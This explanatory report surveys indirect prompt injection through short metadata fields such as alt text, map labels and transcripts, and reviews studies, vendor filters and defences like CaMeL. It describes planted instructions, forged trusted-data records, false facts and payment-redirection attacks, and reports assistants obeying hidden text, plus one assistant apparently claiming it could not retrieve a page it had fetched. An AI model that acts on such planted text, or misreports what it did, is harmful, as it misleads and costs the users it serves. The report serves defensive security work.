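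Codex wrote on its answer sheet that it treated embedded messages to AI as content, not as instructions. Both answer sheets also included a note that the sixth question was missing from the printed page.

Howard ran each assistant once on each version, so the experiment doesn't measure how often assistants act on the hidden text. Whether the assistants did anything wrong is also debatable. Howard correctly argues that the hidden text enlarged the job the user set, but a teacher who asks for a complete answer sheet might prefer an extra answer with an explanation to a missing one.

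The same behaviour could cost users money in other settings. Suppose the description of a puncture-repair video lists the tools a cyclist needs, and the channel's owner has added an expensive one that the repair doesn't require. A user who asks her agent to buy everything on the list could end up paying for that tool, because the list contains no suspicious instruction for the agent to refuse.

A false fact can fit into a task even more easily. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a June 2026 test that used a fake review of earbuds that do not exist. A visible sentence claimed, without a source, that the battery stopped holding its charge after about three months. The page also contained hidden instructions for AI assistants to recommend the earbuds and end their answer with a code.

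The testers gave each of 12 assistants its own copy of the page and asked what a buyer should know. Server logs showed that nine of them fetched it. Only Mistral's assistant followed the hidden instruction, while Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about it. Perplexity fetched the page but claimed that it couldn't retrieve it. The other eight that fetched it answered from its contents. Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE repeated the battery claim as fact, and the remaining four repeated it with a warning that the evidence was weak.

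One assistant in nine followed the order, but half of those that used the page repeated the claim as true. The samples are very small, with one run for every assistant except Perplexity, and the comparison is uneven because only the claim was visible. The claim also answered the user's question, which gave the assistants a good reason to mention it. The same is true of false opening hours on a map and the false captions that Edemacu and Shokri planted.

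*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports a larger experiment on industrial documents, in which 1,953 of 3,000 attacks (65.1 percent) succeeded. The tasks included customs classification and product quality checks. "Falsification" attacks worked best in every task, with success rates from 74 percent in procurement to 97 percent in predictive maintenance. Attempts to extract data or break the output format succeeded 61 to 71 percent of the time. Average success rates by task ranged only from 59.0 to 70.4 percent, so the attacker's aim seems to have mattered more than the subject of the document.

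### Tests with short fields

Most of these experiments used whole pages or documents, which give an attacker plenty of room. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, confined the attacker to one metadata field, the text field for the source of each electricity demand reading. Their agent uses these readings, taken from German data, to adjust electricity generation, and a language model writes a sentence explaining each decision to a human operator.

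Researchers tried five kinds of attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model. Text designed to extract information from elsewhere in the prompt, such as assumptions about the grid's capacity, worked on all three. GPT-4o resisted the other four kinds, while Gemini resisted only one of them.

Raval and colleagues call their experiment a qualitative survey and list only one trial for each combination of model and attack. They warn that some results differ between their table and their chart. The experiment shows that an attack placed in a short source label can work, but not how often one would work on a current model.

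Alt text is one of the few fields with a measured rate. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, created 6,200 social-media-style pages and built a system that searches them for relevant passages before models answer a question. The models followed planted instructions in alt text for 27.8 percent of questions when the only defence was a prompt telling them not to follow instructions in those passages.

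For ARIA labels, which name buttons and other page elements for screen readers, the rate was only 9.6 percent. Guo and Wei do not explain the difference. Their software may have passed fewer ARIA labels to the models, or the models may have ignored them more often.

These rates are much higher than those for the live instructions that Khodayari and colleagues tested, probably in part because Guo and Wei created their attacks for the experiment. On 2,350 real blog, documentation and forum pages, adapting the wording raised the success rate from 22.7 to 28.9 percent. But the models were Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, all far behind the models that run the best agents today. The 27.8 percent is therefore more useful as evidence that alt text can carry an attack than as an estimate of the current risk.

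There appears to be no published success rate for instructions in GIF tags or public map labels. Neither Imperva's attack through a shared location nor the PINA experiments on navigation agents provide one.

### Newer models in working agents

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested five recent models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5, GPT-5.3-Codex and Kimi K2.5) in OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Imperva attacked. They connected it to real email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet, all of which they controlled. An attack counted as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal, such as transferring money. The success rate over 169 attacks ranged from 10.7 to 29.6 percent across the models.

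All 15 attacks that used messages from strangers in group chats succeeded against every model. They account for most of the 18 successful attacks (10.7 percent) against the most resistant model. Only 3 of the other 154 attacks worked against it, or about 2 percent. Against the least resistant model, 50 attacks succeeded, including 35 of those 154, or about 23 percent.

Zhao and colleagues note that agent software can pass a group message to the model in a role meant for instructions. A model's skill at ignoring orders in tool results doesn't help if the software presents a stranger's message as a request from the user. A connector's developer could make the same mistake with a photo description or a bookmark's title, for example by pasting it into the user's message, and a better model might not compensate for the error.

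An injection's wording can matter as much as the model. In *Mobile Probe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in emails, messages, posts and similar content to attack agents that operate a phone by reading its screen. Fixed, handwritten text succeeded in 10.6 percent of trials on two agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 40.9 percent on a small open model. When software rewrote the text after each failure, for up to 15 rounds, attacks succeeded in 78 to 82 percent of trials on all three agents, and the small model was no longer more vulnerable.

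Someone who plants text on a public map can't normally watch a victim's agent and try again. But they could practise on their own copy of a popular agent, so the rate for fixed text may understate the risk. A place name, though, has far less room for persuasion than an email. Jin and colleagues left out phone notifications partly because they can hold so little text, and did not test labels or tags.

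AI developers run their own tests before releasing a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports on the models' abilities and risks. According to Zhao and colleagues, it includes results from ART, a benchmark built from a public competition with 1.8 million submitted attacks. It also covers adaptive attacks on agents that write code, use a computer or browse the web.

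An ART score covers attacks with many aims, from leaking confidential information to making unauthorised payments, so it is hard to tell from the score how often a model would obey an instruction in a photo's description. Most of the benchmark is private, which makes it harder for attackers or developers to tailor their work to it, but outsiders cannot repeat the full test with their own connector.

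### Do field names help?

JSON puts each piece of text under a field name, which might help a model keep a stranger's description separate from the facts that the service supplies. The results for HTML give this some support, since models followed fewer planted instructions when their input included the page's structure.

Choi and colleagues measured how often models mistake a stranger's text for trusted metadata. They asked six models simple questions about tool results and web pages, such as who wrote the first comment. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's false information.

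| Model | False answers on JSON | False answers on web page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The models' accuracy without planted text did not reliably predict how they would do under attack. GPT-5.2 completed 97.8 percent of the web page tasks correctly when no text was planted, but every attack on its web page data succeeded. With JSON data, even the best model gave the attacker's answer in almost a third of the attacks.

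The attacker has to know how the agent's software arranges its data, which Choi and colleagues consider realistic. They demonstrated the weakness in several products and could make three web agents, including Claude in Chrome, click on something the attacker chose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

Planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7 percent of attempts against an agent running GPT-5.2 with some of the strongest published defences, but text posing as trusted data succeeded in up to 50 percent.

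Field names may therefore make an agent less likely to obey the heron sentence, but they don't guarantee that it can tell who supplied a fact. If the bicycle picture's description contained a forged clearance, the woman could still end up publishing the picture in her newsletter without permission.

### What moves the rate

The success rate depends on how the text reaches the model as well as on what it contains. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), instructions in hidden Unicode characters, which a screen doesn't display, succeeded in 116 of 455 runs when they arrived in a file, but never when they arrived as ordinary text. Plain instructions succeeded at nearly the same rate by both routes (5.9 percent in a file and 5.5 percent as text). A developer who tests a connector by pasting sample descriptions into a chat window could miss an attack that works through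 the connector.

An instruction also has to reach the agent before the task is finished. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a test with 20 tasks in which the planted text arrived after one to five tool calls. The attack's estimated chance of success fell from about 59 percent after the first call to about 14 percent after the third, partly because some tasks needed fewer calls and the agent could finish without seeing the text. Similarly, when Jin and colleagues put planted text in a fixed place, their agents missed it in 12 to 23 percent of tasks.

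This favours fields that an agent reads early, such as video titles, although a title leaves an attacker far less room than a transcript.

Attacks also succeed more often when they don't interfere with the user's task. With the adapted text and fake dialogs that Jin and colleagues used, attempts to stop the agent from finishing its task succeeded 75 to 81 percent of the time, compared with 85 to 92 percent for attempts to leak information or make it take an unauthorised action. The difference is moderate, but it is consistent with Howard's quiz, where the assistants rejected the strange requests and answered the extra algebra question.

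It is less clear whether having a payment tool makes a model more likely to follow injected instructions, because none of these experiments gave the same model the same text and task both with and without one. The tool does allow more serious harm, since a mistake that might otherwise put a false sentence in a summary could send money to a criminal.

For the photo service, the distinction between instructions and factual claims probably matters most. A strong current model would usually ignore a crude instruction to end every answer with "heron" if the connector delivered it as data. It would have much less reason to reject a plausible claim that the red bicycle won a race in 1903. A developer who measures only how often an agent obeys planted instructions would miss this second problem.

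## Why do input filters overlook these fields?

An input filter can stop a planted instruction only if the developer sends the filter the text that contains it. By default, the filters that Microsoft and Amazon sell look for attacks mainly in what the agent's user types. Their filters and Google's can also check tool results, but the developer has to switch this on or write code for it. The vendors document these defaults and options, but nobody appears to have counted how many developers add the tool-result checks. Several of the likely reasons for skipping them are inferences from how filters work.

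### From a string to a verdict

A filter takes a string, or piece of text, and classifies it. The simplest kind compares the string with a list of known phrases. This is fast and takes little computing power, but it misses any wording that isn't on the list, as did Khodayari and colleagues' search of the web.

Commercial filters mostly use a classifier, a model trained to tell attacks from harmless text. The classifier estimates how likely a string is to be an attack, and the developer can often set how high that estimate must be to raise an alarm. Google's filter, Model Armor, has three settings for this threshold. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* explains that "High" flags only near-certain cases, while "Low and above" flags text with even a slight sign of an attack. A developer who picks "Low and above" will miss fewer attacks but get more false alarms on harmless text.

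The agent program then acts on the verdict. Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields, returns two true-or-false values that show whether it detected an attack and whether it blocked the text. Researchers often use a simpler arrangement. In *PIArena*, a platform for comparing attacks and defences (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), each detector judged the context as a whole. If a detector found an attack, the user got a fixed refusal instead of an answer.

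### What the vendors' filters check

| Filter | What it checks for injection by default | Tool results | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | The user's latest message | Optional and in preview, for some agents and tools | 10,000 characters per request |
| Google Model Armor | Whatever prompts and responses the developer routes through it | On Google's own Model Context Protocol servers, once the developer enables it | 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters |
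| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Text that the developer has tagged as the user's, in two of its interfaces | Through Amazon's agent gateway since June 2026, or the developer's own code | None given in the guide to prompt attacks |

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection "document attacks". The default settings it lists for text models include a check for attacks typed by the user but not one for document attacks. In the older version of its developer portal, the document check runs only if the developer has turned it on and put tags around the retrieved text. If a connector pastes photo descriptions into the user's message without those tags, the descriptions get only the check designed for attacks typed by the user.

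Microsoft can also check what a tool returns before the text enters an agent's memory. This feature is in preview and is available only for agents built in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, whose developers have to add it to the agent's settings. It also works only with tools that support it. Microsoft lists eight, including Bing search and browser automation, but Model Context Protocol connectors are not among them. If that list is still current, titles from a GIF library added through such a connector would go unchecked even with the feature turned on.

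When a developer enables Google's project-wide setting for the Model Context Protocol, Model Armor checks an agent's calls to tools on Google's servers and the replies, according to Google Cloud. It does not check lists of tools or "resources", the protocol's term for data that a server offers for reading without a tool call. The sample command in Google's guide turns on the filters for malicious links and dangerous content but not the one for prompt injection, so a developer who copied it would still have to enable that filter. The setting does not cover connectors to other companies' servers, so their developers would have to send the results to Model Armor themselves.

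Model Armor also doesn't decode URL-encoded text, in which codes replace spaces and some other characters in a web address. Microsoft studied "Summarize with AI" buttons whose prompts were part of web addresses. A filter could therefore miss such a prompt in a saved bookmark unless the connector decodes the address first, though nobody seems to have tested this.

AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as "user prompts". In one of its examples, a bank's customer tells the bank's assistant to become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. In two of the interfaces for calling a model, the developer has to put tags around the user's words, and the filter looks for attacks only inside the tags. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that without tags, the prompt-attack filter doesn't run, although Amazon's other filters check the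 whole prompt.

Amazon has since added checks on tool inputs and outputs at a gateway outside the agent's code, as described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (17 June 2026). The AWS security blog also shows developers how to write a function that checks tool results. Other companies' software can call Amazon's filter too. One such product, agentgateway, checks the system prompt and ordinary messages by default, but checks tool call content only if the developer sets an option.

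The word "input" may mislead some developers. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends "input guardrails" for blocking users' requests and separate "tool guardrails" for checking tool results. A developer who adds input guardrails might reasonably believe they cover everything that goes into the model.

Meta's Prompt Guard, one of four detectors that Geng and colleagues tested, is a model that developers can run themselves. Inside an agent, it checks only the strings that the developer's code passes to it.

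Length limits matter mainly for transcripts. An hour of speech, at 9,000 words, is roughly 50,000 characters. Prompt Shields accepts a prompt of up to 10,000 characters, or up to five documents totaling 10,000 characters, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. Longer requests return an error. TrueFoundry, whose gateway can send text to Prompt Shields, avoids this by splitting text into pieces of at most 9,500 characters, so the transcript would need six pieces.

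Google's limit fits about five hours of speech. If a text exceeds the limit and the filter finds no attack, Google Cloud returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND". A program that blocks text only when the filter reports a match would let such a transcript through.

### A trusted service with unknown authors

One reason for leaving tool results unchecked, according to vendors' advice, is trust in their source. In its guide to tags, AWS describes an application that searches documents before answering. It suggests that the developer may need to check only the user's question, because the search results are "from trusted sources", and adds that checking less text improves performance and reduces cost. In its guidance on securing agents, AWS calls user inputs "the primary attack vector". Microsoft suggests that developers who get too many false alarms consider whether to exempt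 trusted sources from the document check.

This advice makes sense for a company that searches its own manuals, because its staff wrote them. It doesn't work for a photo service where users write the descriptions. The service's reputation is a reason to trust the upload date, but not the description. Both arrive in the same response, so a developer could easily trust them equally. It is an inference that developers do this with services like GIPHY or Google Maps, because the vendors' examples involve documentation, not public uploads.

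The word "user" is also ambiguous. In these guides, it means the person talking to the agent. The stranger who described the red bicycle is a user of the photo service, so a filter that checks "user input" will never receive his sentence.

A developer could decide what to filter by field instead of by service. The filter could skip the width in pixels but always check the description. This requires knowing who writes each field, which is sometimes hard to find out. GIPHY, for example, doesn't document where its titles come from.

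### Checks designed for other problems

A developer might also assume that the platform has already checked the text, though this is an inference. Platforms such as GIPHY and Google Maps check mostly for abuse, spam and misleading content, so text that passes can still contain an instruction for an agent.

Many programs also "escape" text from strangers by replacing characters that have a special meaning in code. On a web page, for instance, escaping turns the angle bracket that opens a piece of code into a harmless symbol, so the browser displays the code instead of running it. This method works well against malicious form entries, and developers have used it for many years.

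Escaping does nothing to an instruction in plain English. Microsoft recommends escaping documents before sending them to Prompt Shields, so that its software can tell where they begin and end. In the sample email, escaping turns an accented letter and the line breaks into codes but leaves the words the same. The heron sentence contains only letters, spaces and ordinary punctuation, so it would come through as the stranger typed it. A developer who sees "sanitised" next to a field in a library's documentation may not realise that the sentence in it can still influence a model.

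### Out of sight or too late

*Hidden prompts in HTML*, a blog post from the web-data company Dataprovider, notes that human reviewers often don't see alt text or meta tags. This low visibility plausibly leads developers to neglect these fields, but that is an inference, since the post reports no test of any filter. For example, a developer trying out a photo agent sees pictures and a reply in the chat window, but has to open the raw tool result to see the paragraph a stranger wrote to accompany each picture.

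A filter can also miss these fields because it runs too early. This too is an inference, from the order in which an agent program works. Suppose the woman with the newsletter pastes in a link to the article about bicycle lights and asks for a summary. The filter checks her message, which contains a request and a web address. The agent program then fetches the page and adds its title and preview text to the context. Unless the program runs the filter again, nothing checks that text. The agent that Lan and colleagues tested loaded titles and preview tags this way, after the user's request.

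Transcripts have a similar problem, because a platform may check a video when the owner uploads it and generate the captions later. Model Armor doesn't support audio or video, so a company that uses it can't check speech until it has a transcript. Text can also change after a check, as when an attacker edits a YouTube comment after the creator has read it.

Saving the verdict doesn't fully solve this. Model Armor evaluates each prompt and response separately, without history. If a bookmark service fetches a page again in October, the developer must check the new summary, even though the March version passed.

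### Why "Keep left" looks like an attack

Even when a filter receives a metadata field, the field may contain too little text to judge well. A planted instruction in a long email often comes with other clues, such as a sudden change of subject or tone, but a four-word map label offers very few. This weakness is an inference, since the vendors don't document it, but Geng and colleagues found that many defences work well on some tasks and poorly on others. A filter that performs well on emails could therefore do badly on GIF tags. Nobody appears to have published error rates for such short fields.

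Harmless metadata also often contains commands. A map label may read "Keep left", a video title "Watch to the end", and a bookmark title "Forget everything you know about brake pads". Microsoft describes ten classes of document attack, six of which are kinds of command, such as to push certain information or block a feature. The brake-pad title resembles another class, which covers requests to ignore or forget earlier rules.

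Whether a command is harmful can depend on what the user wanted. "Call before you visit" on a florist's listing is useful advice if the user asked how to collect an order, but if she only wanted the address, an agent that called the shop would have gone beyond its task. A filter that receives only the label can't distinguish these cases.

Some recent guardrails therefore judge text against the user's task. To test how well models do this, Lee and Choi (2026) assembled 9,954 pairs for *Beyond the Verdict*, each with a user's instruction and a screenshot of a real web page with a line of text added. In 62 percent of the pairs, the added text would divert the agent from the instruction. In 24 percent it asked for something the user wanted anyway, and in the rest it was neutral. The researchers used the same prompt to ask six models that can read images whether any text on the page conflicted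 with the instruction and, if so, where it was.

The best of them, GPT-5.6-luna, detected and correctly located 64 percent of the attacks. It located 88.6 percent of those it detected, so it must have detected about 72 percent (0.640 ÷ 0.886). By the same calculation, Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model, detected about 48 percent. Even with the user's task available, these general-purpose models missed more than a quarter of the attacks.

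A second test is closer to the problem with "Keep left". Lee and Choi took attacks that a model had correctly flagged and wrote a new user instruction that endorsed the flagged command. A guardrail that compares the command with the task should now accept it. GPT-5.6-luna did so in 99.9 percent of cases, but Qwen3-VL-32B did so in only 58.7 percent and still flagged the rest, even though the user had asked for them. This test used only text, so it is more relevant to metadata than the screenshots are, but the commands came from text written for web pages, and map labels or tags might give different results.

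The researchers also tried splitting the comparison into two steps. The model first reduces the suspicious text to a single command without access to the user's instruction, then decides whether obeying that command would depart from the instruction. This made some models more consistent. Lee and Choi mention two related systems by other teams. AlignSentinel sorts text into conflicting instructions, compatible instructions and text with no instruction, and WebAgentGuard is a model trained to protect web agents.

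The drawback for developers is that such a guardrail needs the user's request along with every piece of text, and the models in this test are much bigger than a typical classifier. These models would also find little sign of an attack in a caption that contained a false fact but no command. Geng and colleagues describe this as a fundamental difficulty. When the attacker's aim matches the user's task, for example because both involve answering the same question, the attack becomes disinformation and many defences stop working. The false captions about a singer's earrings were an example.

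### Three hundred strings

False alarms give developers a practical reason to check less text. As an illustration, suppose a photo search returns 50 results with six text fields each, and the developer sends every field to the filter separately. That makes 300 strings. Suppose also that all of them are harmless, that the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless strings, and that its errors are independent of each other. The chance of at least one false alarm is then:

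1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A filter that correctly passes 99 percent of harmless strings would still raise a false alarm in 95 percent of harmless searches. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless strings, it would raise one in about 26 percent of those searches. To bring that down to 1 percent, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless string in 30,000.

| What the developer checks | Strings | Chance of a false alarm at a 1% error rate | At a 0.1% error rate |
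|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| The request's 50 results, description only | 50 | 39% | 5% |
| The request's 50 results, all six fields | 300 | 95% | 26% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because strings from the same search resemble each other. A filter that wrongly flags one "Keep left" will probably flag the next one too. At the same overall error rate, the false alarms would then fall in fewer searches. For example, requests for driving directions might fail almost every time, while photo searches might rarely fail.

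Nearly all the alarms would also be false if planted text is rare. If 1,000 searches contained ten planted strings in total, the filter might catch nine of them, but at a 1 percent error rate it would also flag about 3,000 harmless strings. Only one alarm in 334 would then be real, and an employee who had to read them all would soon stop taking them seriously.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the agent program does next. When Microsoft's check finds an attack in a tool result, the agent "stops operating immediately", and Microsoft lists no option to record the alarm for agents without blocking anything. If a developer applied the same rule to 300 separate strings with a 1 percent false alarm rate, the woman with the newsletter would get her pictures about one time in twenty. If the program removed only the flagged strings, she would lose three of the 300 on average and might never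 notice, unless one of them was the description she needed.

In its overview of Model Armor, Google Cloud accepts that the "Low and above" setting may suit prompt injection detection where a missed attack would be serious. It still recommends starting with "High" or "Medium and above", and choosing "High" for applications like Gemini Enterprise to avoid false alarms. But a higher threshold applies to every field, so the filter also becomes more likely to miss attacks in the main text.

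Developers therefore have a reason to check only the description. In the example, this cuts the chance of a false alarm from 95 to 39 percent, and checking only the user's request cuts it to 1 percent. Users would complain less after each change, but the developer would have no comparable sign of the attacks that got through in titles, tags and usernames, because the filter would never receive those fields. No vendor has documented developers making this choice, so it is another inference, but it fits the advice to exempt trusted sources.

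The number of calls is also a problem. Google Cloud allows a project 1,200 Model Armor calls a minute by default, enough for four searches with 300 strings each if each string takes one call. Prompt Shields accepts five documents per request, so checking 300 strings would take 60 requests.

### Checking the whole record at once

A developer could instead join all 300 strings and send them to the filter together. Microsoft's check on tool results already covers the full reply. The filter then returns one verdict per search, with only one chance of a false alarm, although the error rate may differ between a long text and a short label. The filter also receives each field with its neighbours, so "Keep left" looks less suspicious between a road name and a junction number, and instructions spread over several fields are easier to detect.

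The main disadvantage of checking the whole reply at once is that the verdict doesn't identify the bad field, so the user could lose all 50 pictures over one alarm. A planted sentence would also be a tiny part of the text. Geng and colleagues included long documents in their tests partly for this reason, but the effect on search results full of short fields is unknown. At an average of 60 characters, 300 strings come to 18,000 characters, which is too much for one Prompt Shields request, and a careless split could cut a planted sentence in half. The strings would fit easily in a Model Armor request, but Google charges by the token, so combining them reduces the number of calls but not the amount of text the developer pays to check.

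Checking each photo's record separately seems a better starting point for the photo service. If a filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless records, 39 percent of searches would still raise at least one false alarm. But each alarm would remove only one picture, and the woman would lose one every two searches on average. The developer can measure the real error rate over a few days of ordinary photo searches before blocking anything, because Model Armor has a mode that only logs its alarms. Google recommends starting with that mode.

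## What protects an agent that has to read these fields?

An input filter has to recognise planted text to block it, and it often doesn't receive these fields. Other defences limit what planted text can do even if it goes undetected. None of them stops every attack, so builders combine several, usually starting with the easiest to implement.

Suppose a user asks a trip-planning agent to plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city. The agent searches a map service that returns 20 places, each with eight text fields: name, address, opening hours, website, description, the photo's alt text, a review and the reviewer's username. That makes 160 strings, and strangers may have written any of them. The agent can also read the user's calendar, add events to it, send email and book tables.

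### Dropping and trimming fields

The builder can print a raw tool result to see its fields, then have the connector delete, by name, every field the task doesn't need. *We Need a Same-Origin Policy for AI Agents*, a blog post by jeybird248, retells a case attributed to the security company CrowdStrike. A job applicant hid 120 lines of instructions in the metadata of a headshot, and a hiring platform's agent followed them. The platform probably had no use for that text, so its connector could have discarded it.

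For a basic plan, the trip planner doesn't need the website, username, alt text, review or description. The connector replaces the address with map coordinates and converts the opening hours into times, rejecting anything that isn't a time. Only the name remains as free text. If the connector cuts each name to 80 characters, strangers can write at most 20 × 80 = 1,600 characters of what the model reads. If it passed along all 160 strings with a limit of 500 characters each, they could write 80,000. Few real names would be cut short, since even the 58-letter name of a Welsh village would fit.

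The heron sentence would fit too. All three harms remain possible, though in smaller forms:

| Harm | What trimming removes | What a stranger can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys an instruction | Long, persuasive text, and any instruction outside the name | Put a short command in a place's name |
| The agent believes a false fact | False claims in descriptions, reviews and alt text | Add "closed for repairs" to a name, or enter false opening hours in the right format |
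| The agent mistakes a stranger's text for the service's record | Most of the room for imitating a record | Write a name that seems to end early, followed by what looks like a top rating |

The connector can make the last trick harder by stripping quotation marks and brackets from names. When Choi and colleagues stripped such characters from untrusted fields, the rate of false answers on JSON fell from 31–43 percent to at most 3 percent. But accuracy on harmless questions also fell by 10 to 17 percentage points, because the stripping damaged web addresses and file paths in some fields. Place names rarely contain either, so the trip planner should lose less accuracy.

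Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, used a language model to trim tool results. Before each tool call, the model specifies what data it expects, in what format and within what limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the call, it extracts only that data from the result. For long texts such as emails, a second check tests whether the model tries to call a tool when given the text. If it does, the model removes the words that triggered the call.

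They tested this on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo. The last two columns show the strongest of their three attacks.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Extraction only | Extraction and check | Attack success, no defence | Extraction and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 54.6% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 63.9% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

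The combination stopped nearly every attack, but Qwen3-32B then failed more than half of its ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to mistakes the models make during the extra processing. Filtering with a fixed list of fields avoids those mistakes, and planted text can't influence the filter because it is ordinary code. But the connector may delete a description that contains the answer to a question the builder didn't foresee, such as whether a place has step-free access.

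Yu and colleagues also describe an attack that their method misses. A user asks an agent to pay a doctor, and a planted record lists the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format and the agent calls only the payment tool the user wanted, so neither check detects the attack.

### Labelling what strangers wrote

When the connector passes the remaining free text to the model, it can label the text as written by strangers. It can also record the author and source separately for the agent program to use.

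Simple delimiters don't help much. Yu and colleagues put special quotation marks around tool results and told the model to ignore commands inside them. This reduced the success rate of their strongest attack on gpt-oss-120b only from 26.5 to 23.3 percent. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) got better results by adding a written safety reminder to every tool result. The reminder cut the attack success rate from 34.6 to 0.1 percent on Qwen3.5-27B but made no useful difference on the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B.

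An attacker can imitate a field name that never changes. Choi and colleagues therefore added six random characters to every field name and told the model to trust only names with the correct ending. This lowered false answers on JSON to at most 3 percent and, unlike stripping characters, reduced accuracy only slightly with most models.

In a working agent, the same measure only lowered the attack success rate from 49.1 to 28.7 percent. The attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a false payment among payments it was adding up. An attacker could get a fake 21st place into the trip plan the same way. The connector can count the real records, so it could give the model the expected total of 20, but nobody appears to have tested whether that helps.

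The separate record is harder to forge because it isn't carried in text that strangers write. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for agent builders, recommends filtering data by author for an internal coding agent, which keeps outsiders' text out of its context. The trip planner could likewise accept descriptions only from verified business owners. That would exclude vandals, but owners have reasons to exaggerate.

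### A reader without tools

Reviews contain information the user wants, so an agent that ignores them plans a worse trip. A second model, the reader, can process the reviews. It has no tools and returns only fixed-form answers. The main model plans the trip and calls the tools but never receives the reviews. Willison proposed this division in 2023.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the model that reads the untrusted text return only four kinds of answer: whole numbers, decimals, yes or no, and a choice from a list the builder wrote. None of these can contain a stranger's instruction. Because a long series of numbers could encode text, Jacob and colleagues also limit how many values the model can return at once.

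Jacob and colleagues built a shopping agent that turns each review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product (from 0 to 10) and one for how relevant it is. They also built a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent, and report that the attack success rate fell to zero for all three. The trip planner could score restaurant reviews the same way, and have the reader answer yes or no on whether a description mentions step-free access.

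That result covers only the main model. The reader model can still follow planted instructions, so a restaurant owner could get a score of 10 by posting a fake review that includes an instruction to give that score. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading content from their claim.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving each piece of outside text to a separate reader, so that one piece can't affect the answer about another. Ordinary code can then combine the answers in a way that limits the effect of a single bad one. Suppose five honest reviews score 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A fake 10 raises their average from 4.8 to 5.7 but leaves the median at 5. Several fake reviews would move the median too.

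The builder pays for extra model calls and must choose the questions in advance. An agent that receives only scores can rank cafés, but it can't tell the user what people liked about the one it picked.

### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls the agent's actions as well as what it reads. For the trip planner, it would work roughly like this:

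1. The main model reads the user's request and writes a short program that searches the map, selects places and emails the plan to a friend. It has not yet received any text from strangers.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls a reader without tools whenever it needs information from a stranger's text.
3. The software labels each value with its source and passes the label on to anything computed from that value.
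4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the builder's rules. One rule might forbid sending email to an address that came from the map.

A command in a place name can't add an email to the program, because the main model has already written the program. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that, without the labels, planted text could still change the contents of the planned email.

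Choi and colleagues tested several defences on an agent running GPT-5.2, using text that posed as trusted data:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| Random endings on field names | 83.3% | 28.7% |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against rules | 81.4% | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 36.5% | 0% |

In its normal mode, CaMeL let 23.1 percent of the attacks succeed. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that lost labels when the reader extracted values from a tool result, and reported it to CaMeL's developers. Strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did with no defence.

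Strict mode also tracks indirect influence, which is easy to miss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes a gap in CaMeL's tracking when a program skips one of its branches. Suppose the trip planner's program starts with "book a table: yes" and changes this to "no" only if a description reports that the restaurant has closed. If the description doesn't report a closure, the "yes" has no label, even though it depended on a stranger's text.

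Later systems try to keep the agent more useful. Fides, another 2025 system, can let yes-or-no answers and fixed choices through unchecked, because a stranger can influence so little through them. Garby notes that this option was off in Fides's own evaluation. *APPA* (2026) can confine the reading of untrusted data to a separate part of the session, so that the main part keeps permissions it would otherwise lose for the rest of the task. It completed 64.2 to 91 percent of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

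Saved text needs labels that outlast the task in which it was saved, because an agent may copy a page's summary into a bookmark in March and read it in October. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels attached to stored results across requests.

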